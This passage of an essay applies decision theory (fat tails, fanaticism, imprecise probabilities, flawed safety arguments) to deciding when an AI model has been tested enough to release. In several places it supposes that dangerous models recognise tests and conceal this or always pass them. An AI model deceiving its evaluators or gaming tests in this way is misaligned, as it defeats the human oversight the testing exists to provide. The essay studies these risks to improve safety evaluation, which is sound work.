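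Nordhaus also asks how fat the tail has to be for the objection to hold. In his simplified model, the probability of very low consumption shrinks as a power k of consumption, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With k at about 3, the expected value would stop being finite only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. For declines of more than 70%, his estimate of k falls to about 2.4. That would lower the threshold to 3.4, which is still well above the value of 2 that Weitzman thinks plausible.

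This evidence is a weaker answer to Weitzman than it looks. Nordhaus's data come from national disasters, mostly wars and collapses in commodity prices, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. The data include no global catastrophe, and Weitzman's argument is about events that are not in the historical record.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that economists can easily remove the infinity, for example by capping the loss or cutting off the tail. But the result is then a large finite number whose size depends on where they put the cap. He also points out that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his own climate models, so if it breaks down in extreme cases, those models are fragile too. He calls the sensitivity of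 economists' results to subjective assumptions "an inconvenient truth to be lived with."

Nordhaus has a useful way of checking how serious this sensitivity is in a given case. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Planners calculate the best distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in a century, then repeat the calculation with progressively rarer ones included. If the distance settles, the rarer earthquakes matter but the planners can still find an answer. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance. In the testing example, each tenfold increase in L adds only 45 attempts when q is known, but more than triples the number of attempts when q is unknown, until the developer gives up testing.

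### Whether a safe option removes the problem

Other critics point out that an infinite price for the first unit of protection does not mean that people should spend everything. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviews this argument, which Larry Karp and others have made. If people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, even a modest transfer guarantees that future people will never be destitute, and the infinity disappears. Conte and Kelly report Karp's conclusion that society would never transfer more than half of its consumption.

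In the testing example, holding the model back plays the same role as Karp's guaranteed transfer, because the value of holding it back stays at 0 no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Millner doubts that climate policy offers anything so certain, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. He therefore models spending that only makes the worst temperatures less likely. Whether expected welfare is finite then depends on how fat the temperature tail still is after the spending, how quickly damage grows with warming, and how risk-averse people are (η). With a tail taken from a simple model of climate feedbacks and the damage curve from Nordhaus's climate model, welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, the limit falls to about 1.15. Both limits are below the value of 2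 that Weitzman uses for η.

For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether holding back the model prevents the catastrophe. If someone could steal the model, or a rival could soon release a similar one, holding it back also has an expected loss, and the developer would have to compare two uncertain losses that may both have fat tails.

### Putting a value on civilisation

Weitzman himself caps the loss in his model. He supposes that society would accept a small added risk of its own destruction in return for a certain amount of extra consumption, much as a person might accept a slightly greater chance of death for a higher income. Dividing the extra consumption by the added risk gives something like the value of a statistical civilisation, which implies a floor below which consumption cannot fall. With η at 2, a value of 100 times annual consumption, in line with estimates for individual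 lives, puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. A value of 1,000 times annual consumption puts it at about 0.1%.

The dismal theorem describes what happens as this value grows without limit, but the choice of value also matters at ordinary sizes. Weitzman calculates that with a value of 1,000, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. With a value of 100, the same formula gives about 33%.

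Sometimes the bound hardly matters. Conte and Kelly describe a study by Christopher Costello and colleagues in which people would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to eliminate climate damage, whether the highest possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. The study assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20%. But in another study they describe, by Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault, people would pay 10% of consumption a year if consumption could fall no lower than 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth of that level.

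Millner thinks the critics' strongest argument concerns the utility function. He proposes a smooth alternative that stays finite at zero consumption, which avoids a sudden cut-off. One parameter controls how bad zero consumption is. The price of future consumption varies by a factor of about 10⁸ as this parameter goes from 0.001 to 1, but is fairly stable above 1. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of the parameter are far above 1 while others are negative, so economists can't yet say whether people's preferences fall in the stable range.

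Even if the loss is finite for each person, it may not be finite for society. Millner gives an example in which every individual regards ruin as finitely bad, but some are far more risk-averse than others. The sum of their expected utilities can still be infinite because of a very small number of extremely risk-averse people. He also objects that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a catastrophe by the average welfare of whoever is alive, when a real one would change how many people there are. He prefers to measure social welfare as population size times the amount by which average welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. This makes catastrophes count for less, but someone still has to choose the critical level.

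### What the bounds do to a testing decision

A developer can avoid the trouble with an unknown q by assuming q is never below some minimum. Suppose L is 1,000,000 and the developer considers every value of q from that minimum up to 1 equally likely.

| Smallest q the developer allows for | Best number of attempts | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 731 | 0.81 | Test, and release if clean |
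| 0.1% | about 3,580 | 0.46 | Test, and release if clean |
| 0.01% | about 8,800 | −0.46 | Hold without testing |

The developer can't check the minimum by repeating the same test. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 attempts with no detections even to rule out a detection rate of 0.01%.

Capping the loss makes its average finite, but the average then depends on the cap. Suppose the loss, in units of B, is at least 1,000 and the chance that it exceeds any larger amount x is √(1,000/x), so that a loss above 100,000 has a probability of 10%. Without a cap, the average loss is infinite. If the developer caps the loss at a million, the average is about 62,000. If the cap is a hundred million, the average is about 630,000.

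When q is known to be 5%, the choice of cap makes little difference, because the best number of attempts is 247 with the lower cap and 292 with the higher one. When q could be anything from 0 to 1, the lower cap leads the developer to run about 2,500 attempts and release the model if they are clean, while the higher cap leads the developer to hold it without testing. Nordhaus's finite loss therefore answers the objection best when the developer has good evidence about how often the test catches a real danger. Without that evidence, the decision depends on whether the worst loss is a million or a hundred million times B, which no test result can help settle.

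## The objection that tiny probabilities should not decide

With Nordhaus's finite loss, the expected loss is no longer infinite, but an extremely unlikely disaster can still settle the decision. Suppose L is a trillion times B. A one-in-a-billion chance that the model is dangerous then carries an expected loss of 1,000 times B, so the developer should hold the model back. Many people think something has gone wrong when such a remote possibility outweighs everything else.

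Philosophers call the view behind this result fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it for gains as the claim that, however small a probability is and however good a sure outcome is, that probability of some larger good is better than the sure outcome. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the version for losses, which matters more for safety testing. It holds that for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse. Expected-value reasoning implies both claims if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

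### Pascal's mugging

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Pascal's Mugging", a short story against this kind of reasoning. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. Eventually the reward is so large that handing over the wallet is the better bet, even if there is only a minute chance that the mugger is telling the truth.

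A critic could stop any release in the same way, without offering evidence about the model. In the running example, passing the test justifies release only if L is below 0.891/(pβ). That limit is about 1,800 when the miss rate β is 5%, and about 89 million when it is one in a million. Any miss rate above zero gives a finite limit, so the critic can always describe a catastrophe with a larger L.

More testing does not solve this, because the developer can never be certain that the test would catch every kind of danger. If the detection rate q were known to be 5%, the cost of testing would not use up the benefit of release until L reached about 10^197. But if one dangerous model in a billion would always pass, release is wrong once L exceeds about 89 billion. If L may grow without limit, no amount of testing is enough.

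An enthusiast could use the same reasoning to argue against testing, by claiming that the model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unimaginably large benefit. The developer would then have to release it untested.

### The devil's bargain

Rejecting fanaticism has its own problems. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

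Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects must take one of three positions on such a series.

- A reckless theory approves of the whole series, and so prefers a minute chance of an enormous prize to a sure good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects one of the swaps, and so implies that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
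- A non-transitive theory approves of every swap but not of the series, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same choice arises for losses. Someone might think a 99.9% chance of losing 10 is worse than a certain loss of 1, and a 99.8% chance of losing 100 is worse still. Continuing in this way leads to the view that a tiny chance of a vast loss is worse than the certain loss of 1. To avoid that view, the person must say that some loss is at least as bad as one that is a million times larger but very slightly less likely.

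Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show why timidity is hard to accept. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Suppose also that a timid theory implies that no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. Changing the prize to save 10,000 lives in 99 wins out of 100 and 999 in the other is plainly an improvement. So is changing it again to save 100,000 lives in 99 wins out of 100 and 998 in the other. After a thousand such changes, the unlucky win saves nobody, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. If every change was an improvement, the final ticket is better than the original and the timid theory is wrong.

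They think timidity about losses is even less plausible than timidity about gains, because additional years of misery do not seem to matter less as they accumulate.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson grants that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but he doubts that people's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in a hundred as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million.

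He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must make inconsistent judgements. The following numbers are simpler than his, but the argument is the same.

A thousand people are in danger. The safe option saves one of them for certain, and the risky option has a 1% chance of saving them all. A 1% chance isn't tiny, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Someone who rejects fanaticism at this probability would choose the safe option no matter how many lives the risky one might save. This person also cares about all deaths equally, regardless of where or when they happened, and doesn't know how many people died in a disaster in the ancient Indus Valley. They put the probability of at least k deaths at 0.995^k, so the expected death toll is about 200.

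1. Counting deaths in both places, the safe option has a 60.3% chance of at least 1,100 deaths, and the risky option has a 60.0% chance. The risky option is less likely to reach every other total too. An option that makes every bad total less likely is better, so the person should prefer the risky one.
2. Suppose archaeologists then discover how many people died in the Indus Valley. Whatever the number is, it adds the same fixed amount to both options, so the person is back with the original choice and prefers the safe one.
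3. The person therefore has to choose the risky option now, while knowing that any possible discovery would make them choose the safe one.

The construction also works for much smaller probabilities if the person is uncertain enough about the distant past. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to need years of digging before making a judgement that every possible result would support. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is the lesser evil.

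### Whether fanatics are any more consistent

In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen surveys the arguments on both sides and explains that fanatics violate the same kind of principle. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. A fanatic prefers this game to saving any finite number of lives. A second game that saves one more life in every case must be better. But whatever the result of playing the second game, it is a finite number of lives, so the fanatic would then rather have a new play of the first.

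Someone could exploit this with what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose the fanatic holds the second game and knows that, after seeing the result, they will pay $100 to swap it for the first. They would then pay $50 now to prevent the swap. Yet they could have kept the second game for free by declining every offer.

Kosonen adds that it is unclear whether games with no largest prize can show anything about decisions with finite stakes. A developer who has put some finite limit on L can't be exploited by this particular money pump. She also warns that the alternatives to fanaticism are vulnerable to money pumps too, so consistency is not a clear reason to prefer either side.

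### Limiting the loss or ignoring the probability

One alternative is to bound utility, so that beyond some point worse outcomes hardly count as worse. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility usually require such a bound. In the testing example, a bound works like the caps on loss in the previous section. If the cap is a million times B, the developer treats a catastrophe a thousand times larger than that as no worse than one at the cap, and would rather run a 1% risk of the larger catastrophe than a 1.01% risk of the smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas also object that, if value has a limit, the importance of saving lives today could depend on how many good lives there have been in remote galaxies.

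The other alternative is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended versions of it. Wilkinson points out that Smith's preferred version doesn't prevent fanaticism when the number of outcomes is finite, because it then sets the threshold for ignoring outcomes below the probability of the least likely one.

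A fixed threshold has a different problem, because probabilities change as events unfold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and L is a million times B. A model would cause a catastrophe only if someone stole it, which has a 10% chance, and the thief then misused it, which has a chance of five in a million. The combined chance is one in two million, so today the developer ignores it and sees no reason to spend B on a safeguard that would prevent misuse after a theft. If the model were stolen, though, the chance of catastrophe would rise to five in a million, which is above the threshold, and the developer would buy the safeguard. Because the developer foresees this, it would pay something today to make the later purchase impossible, even though it could just decide not to buy. This is the same pattern as the $50 payment.

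### The stopping rule each view gives

The views lead to quite different testing programmes. The table uses the running example, with p at 1%, and assumes each attempt costs 0.0001.

| View | When to stop | If q is known to be 5% | If q could be anything from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fanaticism, with no limit on L | Never, because no result justifies release | Hold without testing | Hold without testing |
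| Cap L at 1,000,000 | When another attempt would cost more than the expected loss it removes | Release after 301 clean attempts | Hold without testing |
| Ignore dangers below one in a million | When the probability that the model is dangerous falls below one in a million | Release after 182 clean attempts | About 11,200 attempts, which cost more than B |

Giving up transitivity provides no stopping rule at all. A developer might prefer 200 attempts to 100, 300 to 200, and 100 to 300.

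A negligible-risk threshold of one in a million equals the break-even probability when L is a million, but the threshold stays the same whatever L is. If L were a billion, the developer would still release after 182 clean attempts, despite an expected loss of about 880 times B. Using the threshold therefore implies that L is a million, even though people who like thresholds think their main advantage is that nobody has to say how bad the catastrophe would be.

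### A thousand releases at one in a million

A threshold also gives different answers depending on which risks the developer counts together. If a thousand releases each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about one in a thousand. Every developer could therefore truthfully report a risk below the threshold while the industry's combined risk is above it.

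If a regulator applied the one-in-a-million threshold to all thousand releases together, the probability for each model would need to be below about one in a billion. That takes 317 clean attempts instead of 182 if q is 5%, and about 11 million if q could be anything from 0 to 1.

A developer could also apply the threshold to each attempt separately. After 122 clean attempts, the chance that the next one will reveal a danger is below the threshold of one in a million, so the developer would stop testing. The model would still have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being dangerous, which is 20 times the threshold.

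Beckstead and Thomas raise the related problem that an outcome's probability depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Ten more years of happy life could count as one outcome with a probability of a half, or as a huge number of slightly different outcomes that each have a negligible probability. A developer could likewise split "the model causes a catastrophe" into thousands of specific scenarios and dismiss them one at a time. Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting, which adds up the probability of every outcome at least as bad as a given one. If the total is below the threshold, those outcomes count only for breaking ties. This stops the developer from dismissing scenarios separately, but it leaves open whether a thousand releases by different companies should count as one gamble or a thousand.

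The expected-loss calculation avoids this problem because expected losses add up. A thousand releases with an expected loss of 0.002 each have a total expected loss of 2, and the best number of attempts for each model is the same whether the developer considers that model alone or with the others. This is a good reason to prefer the calculation to a threshold for a decision that many companies will repeat.

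### Whether the danger from AI is tiny

The objection matters less if the probability of catastrophe from AI is not tiny. In the survey that Jones used, the median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5% or 10%. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as almost certain. He adds that others object to even a one-in-ten chance.

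These figures are disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, given the potential harm, it would be foolish to ignore the many leading experts who have signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk could make problems such as poverty and climate change more attractive to work on. Both sides could agree that a 5% chance of extinction would matter, but they disagree about whether the chance is anywhere near that.

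The estimates also concern AI as a whole over many years, and the chance that one particular release causes a catastrophe may be far smaller. Even in the running example, where p starts at 1%, after 167 clean attempts at a q of 5% the model has about a two-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and the next attempt has about a one-in-ten-million chance of revealing it. Someone who refuses to count such small chances would stop testing sooner.

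But repeated testing makes the probability of danger tiny only if the test can find nearly every danger. If 1% of dangerous models would pass however often the developer repeated the test, the probability never falls below about 1 in 9,000. Few people would dismiss a 1-in-9,000 chance of catastrophe as they would a mugger's promise. The objection is therefore strongest against demands to test for dangers that nobody has any reason to expect, and weak against further testing of a model with a substantial prior risk and known gaps in its tests.

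### Catastrophe on both sides

So far, we have assigned a value of 0 to holding the model back. Bostrom argues that this is a mistake for superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest calculation counts only people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and lowers death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, they have an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years left, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, x would have to be below a third.

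In later models, Bostrom lets safety improve over time and gives less weight to distant years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it. In one model with safety tests, the developer starts out unsure whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test that the AI fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Testing raises expected utility, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch. The gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

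In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people now alive. Bostrom states this restriction openly and says his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. He also notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be best if future generations count. Haggstrom replies that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He adds that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, and that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble.

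Haggstrom's complaint about preferences is more damaging because it applies even if only living people count. Averaging years of life treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept the second option. Bostrom's later models include some risk aversion, which lengthens the best delay, but he uses a mild form taken from health economics.

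Still, Bostrom's argument can affect a testing decision without the 97% figure. Suppose that holding the model back has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading to an equally large catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful rival would take its place, and that releasing a safe model would remove this risk. If L is a million, holding the model back has an expected loss of 100. A perfect test is then worth about 100 times B, far above the earlier limit of B, because it would let the developer avoid that loss whenever the model was safe.

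A critic can no longer settle the matter by describing a larger catastrophe, because a larger L makes both releasing the model and holding it back worse. When L is very large, the developer should release the model if doing so is less likely to cause a catastrophe than holding it back. With q at 5%, this takes at least 93 clean attempts. It would take 182 if the risk of holding back were one in a million instead. The decision to release now depends almost entirely on the ratio between these two small probabilities, rather than on the size of the loss.

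## The objection that no single probability can be given

The decision in the last section depended on the ratio of two small probabilities, and someone has to supply both. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that this is often impossible. He distinguished risk, where people can work out the chances as a casino or a life insurer does, from uncertainty, where they have no sound way to do so. On his view, the developer's 1% is a guess, and the calculation treats an uncertainty as a risk.

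In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg gave economists a reason to think that people treat known and unknown odds differently. He imagined an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Offered a prize for drawing the right colour, most people would rather bet on red than on black. If they assign a single probability to each colour, this makes sense only if they think black is less likely than red. But most people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. No single probability of black fits both choices. People seem to prefer the bets whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. Defenders of expected utility usually call these choices a mistake, while Ellsberg thought reasonable people could stand by them.

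### Belief as a range of probabilities

One way to make sense of such people is to represent a belief as a range of probabilities. A bettor with a single probability has one fair price, at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell a bet. Wheeler suggests allowing two prices, as a currency exchange desk does. For a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup, Wheeler would pay at most 10 euros and sell for no less than 90. The highest buying price gives a lower probability of 10%, and the lowest selling price gives an upper probability of 90%. Between those prices, Wheeler would neither buy nor sell.

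When no single probability captures a person's belief, philosophers represent it with a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability. The person clearly prefers one option to another only when every member does.

Suppose the developer in the running example can say only that p lies between 0.01% and 10%. That range includes the break-even probability of about 0.1%, so without a test some members of the committee would release the model and others would hold it. A third option is to run the test described earlier, which has a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

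| Probability p that the model is dangerous | Release untested | Hold untested | Release only if it passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.900 | 0 | +0.895 |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0 | +0.391 |
| 10% | −99.1 | 0 | −4.19 |

Each row has a different best action, and running the test doesn't make the committee agree. After a pass, the members' probabilities range from about 0.0006% to 0.61%, and after a fail, from 0.095% to 51%. The break-even probability lies inside both ranges, although after a fail only the most optimistic members would still release the model.

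A longer programme can bring the committee to agree on release. If each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing a danger, 94 clean attempts bring even the member who started at 10% below break-even. The developer needs to know only that p is no higher than 10%. But with an undetectable share of 1%, that member's probability never falls below about 0.12%, which is above break-even, so no number of clean attempts produces agreement.

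### Evidence that widens the range

In this example, a pass lowers both ends of the range and a fail raises both. Evidence can also widen the range whatever it turns out to be, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 50%, because any surplus of black in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. If you then learn that the coin chose urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, because that urn might hold only black marbles or none. The same is true if you learn that it chose urn Y, so you lose the precise 50% whichever urn was chosen.

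The same thing can happen when a developer reads a test transcript. Suppose p is exactly 0.08%, a little below break-even, and there is a 50% chance that the model's written reasoning will mention that it may be in a test. The developer has no idea how such a mention relates to danger. Dangerous models might always mention it, because they are better at recognising tests, or never mention it, because they conceal what they have noticed.

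- If dangerous models always mention it, a mention doubles the probability of danger to 0.16% and silence lowers it to 0.
- If dangerous models never mention it, silence doubles the probability to 0.16% and a mention lowers it to 0.

The developer doesn't know which of these holds, or whether the truth lies in between. So whatever the transcript contains, the probability widens from a precise 0.08% to a range of 0 to 0.16%, which includes the break-even probability.

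Dilation comes from not knowing how the evidence relates to the danger, for example when a test's miss rate is unknown. It can't happen if the test is better than chance and its error rates are known. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the false-alarm rate is 10% and the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, a pass turns the 1% into a range from 0 to 1.1%, and a fail turns it into a range from 0 to 9.2%. The range after a fail starts at 0 because dangerous models might recognise the test and always pass, in which case only safe models would fail.

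### Paying to avoid a free test

Good's theorem doesn't cover decision-makers who have no single prior. They can have reason to refuse free evidence, and even to pay to avoid it.

For the developer whose p is 0.08%, releasing the model without reading the transcript has an expected value of about 0.20. Suppose the developer judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, a cautious rule called gamma-maximin. Once the developer has read the transcript, the range goes up to 0.16%, where releasing has an expected value of −0.60. The developer would therefore hold the model, whatever the transcript contained, and get 0. Foreseeing this, the developer would give up anything less than 0.20 to avoid reading the transcript.

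Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described decisions of this kind in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern go further and argue that ignoring evidence can be sensible. In their example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor doesn't know which, or by how much. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring it gives the best worst-case guarantee.

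Suppose one patient in three has tuberculosis and the rest have flu. A doctor who ignores the patient's address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time, whatever the link between address and disease. If the doctor takes the address into account, the probability of tuberculosis widens from one third to a range from 0 to 100%. The most cautious response to that range is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

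The proof requires the doctor to know nothing about the link. With partial knowledge, ignoring the evidence may or may not be the safest policy. Testers have at least partial knowledge of what most AI test results mean. For example, breaking into a computer during a test hardly makes a model less likely to be dangerous. The case for ignoring evidence applies better to ambiguous signs, such as a model's remarks about being tested, than to clear demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

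Bradley and Steele think it is rational to have imprecise beliefs but that paying to stay ignorant looks irrational, so they ask whether any decision rule allows the beliefs without requiring the payment. They reject gamma-maximin, which requires it, and prefer maximality, a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Under maximality, the developer who has read the transcript may either release or hold, because neither option has the higher expected value under every probability in the set.

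For the committee member who is sure that dangerous models always mention the test, reading the transcript is worth 0.50 if the developer then releases only when the transcript doesn't mention the test, and −0.30 if the developer releases only when it does. Leaving it unread is worth 0.20, so the member can't say that reading is worse without knowing what the committee will do afterwards.

The general proof works the same way. By Good's theorem, each member expects to do at least as well by looking at free evidence and then choosing what they think best. Maximality never rules out those later choices, so no member can be certain that looking is worse, and the rule never obliges anyone to refuse the evidence. The same holds for E-admissibility, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, which keeps only the options that are best under at least one probability in the set. Both rules still permit paying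 to avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better, and conclude that rationality should require only that nobody is *obliged* to refuse.

That still allows a developer to give something up to avoid learning more, which is hard to accept in safety testing. But Bradley and Steele assume what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, in which people predict what they will do later and treat it as outside their present control. Odysseus reasons this way when he has his crew tie him to the mast, because he knows what he will do once he hears the sirens.

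A developer who can make a binding plan can also use an approach called resolute choice. One such plan is to read the transcript and release the model whatever the transcript contains. This plan is worth 0.20 under every probability in the set, the same as leaving the transcript unread. Every committee member would therefore rate paying to avoid the transcript as worse than this plan, so any rule that respects unanimity forbids paying.

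| Decision rule | Would the developer pay to avoid free evidence, if it predicts its later choices? | And if it binds itself to a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a single probability | Never | Never |
| Gamma-maximin | Must do so in some cases | Never |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | May do so in some cases, but need not | Never |

The drawback is that the developer has to keep to the plan even when a fresh look at the evidence might favour something else. Keeping to the plan would be easier if the developer wrote down a release rule before testing began and outsiders could hold it to that rule.

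### When the safety argument may be wrong

So far the range has described the developer's belief before testing. A test report can seem to remove the difficulty by producing a very precise and very low number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

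P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplied together, these give a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, so lowering that figure further would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist at an Oxford conference speaking of probabilities below 10^(−40). With the same allowance for error, the risk would still be one in a million.

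Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but many flawed papers are never retracted. One statistical model suggests that the retraction rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. None of these rates comes from AI testing, where methods are newer and conventions less settled.

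They also separate three places where an argument, including a test report, can fail: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. In the running example, 317 clean attempts would lower the probability of danger from 1% to about one in a billion if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of revealing the danger. The theory is that an AI model that can't do harm in the test can't do it in the world. The probability model includes the assumptions that the attempts are independent and that the detection rate is 5%. The calculation, which multiplies 0.95 by itself 317 times, is the easiest part to check. If the detection rate were really 0.1%, the same 317 clean attempts would lower the probability of danger only from 1% to about 0.7%.

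If the argument fails, the developer's estimate returns to about the initial 1%. The next table uses that figure and varies the chance of a flaw in a report with a claimed probability of one in a billion.

| Chance that the report's argument is flawed | Probability that the model is dangerous | Largest loss L at which release is justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1,000,000,000 |
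| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |

The claimed figure has almost no influence on the result in any row but the top one. Another 317 clean attempts would lower that figure to below one in a quadrillion and leave the other rows as they are. Like the undetectable share in the earlier sections, the chance of a flaw doesn't fall with more testing, so the developer has to reduce it by other means.

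Ord and colleagues agree that, for moderate risks, a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. The correction is trivial in those cases anyway, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Although any argument might be wrong, adding a second that doesn't share the first's weaknesses reduces the chance that both fail. If each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of danger falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000,000. If both depend on the same belief about how dangerous models behave, the chance of danger may hardly fall.

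This argument doesn't escape Knight's difficulty, because somebody still has to say how likely the flaw is. Ord and colleagues rightly reply that crude estimates are enough to show that a very low figure is misleading, but such estimates don't always settle the decision. If the chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the developer can't tell whether release is justified when the loss is between about 1,000 and 100,000 times B.

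### Whether every choice implies a probability

The standard Bayesian answer to people who decline to give a probability is that the developer still has to do something with the model. Releasing it untested makes sense only if p is below the break-even value, and holding it back makes sense only if p is above it. Whatever the developer does, it acts as if it had a view about p, so it might as well state that view and let others criticise it.

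A single choice reveals very little about p, though. Someone who holds back the model might think p is 0.2% or 90%. Several choices taken together may not fit any single value of p. Imagine a contract that pays 100 if an outside laboratory later finds the model dangerous. A developer whose range runs from 0.01% to 10% would pay at most 0.01 for the contract and sell it for no less than 10. At a price of 1 it would neither buy nor sell, and someone with a single probability would be content to do neither only if p were exactly 1%. The developer would also do neither at a price of 0.5, which would require p to be exactly 0.5%. No single probability fits the choices of Ellsberg's bettors either. Wheeler accepts that a Bayesian could bully someone into naming a price, but points out that being forced to name one is a different decision problem.

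The Bayesian has a stronger objection. Suppose a trader offers the developer the contract for 0.5, then offers to buy it back for 1. Accepting both offers guarantees a profit of 0.5, but if the developer judges each offer separately, they are free to refuse both. Philosophers who want single probabilities, among them Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, can fairly ask why refusing both would be rational.

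The reply that worked for free evidence also applies here. A developer who knows that both offers are coming can compare whole plans, and buying then selling is better than refusing both, whatever the value of p. The difficulty remains only for someone who considers each offer alone and won't be bound by an earlier plan.

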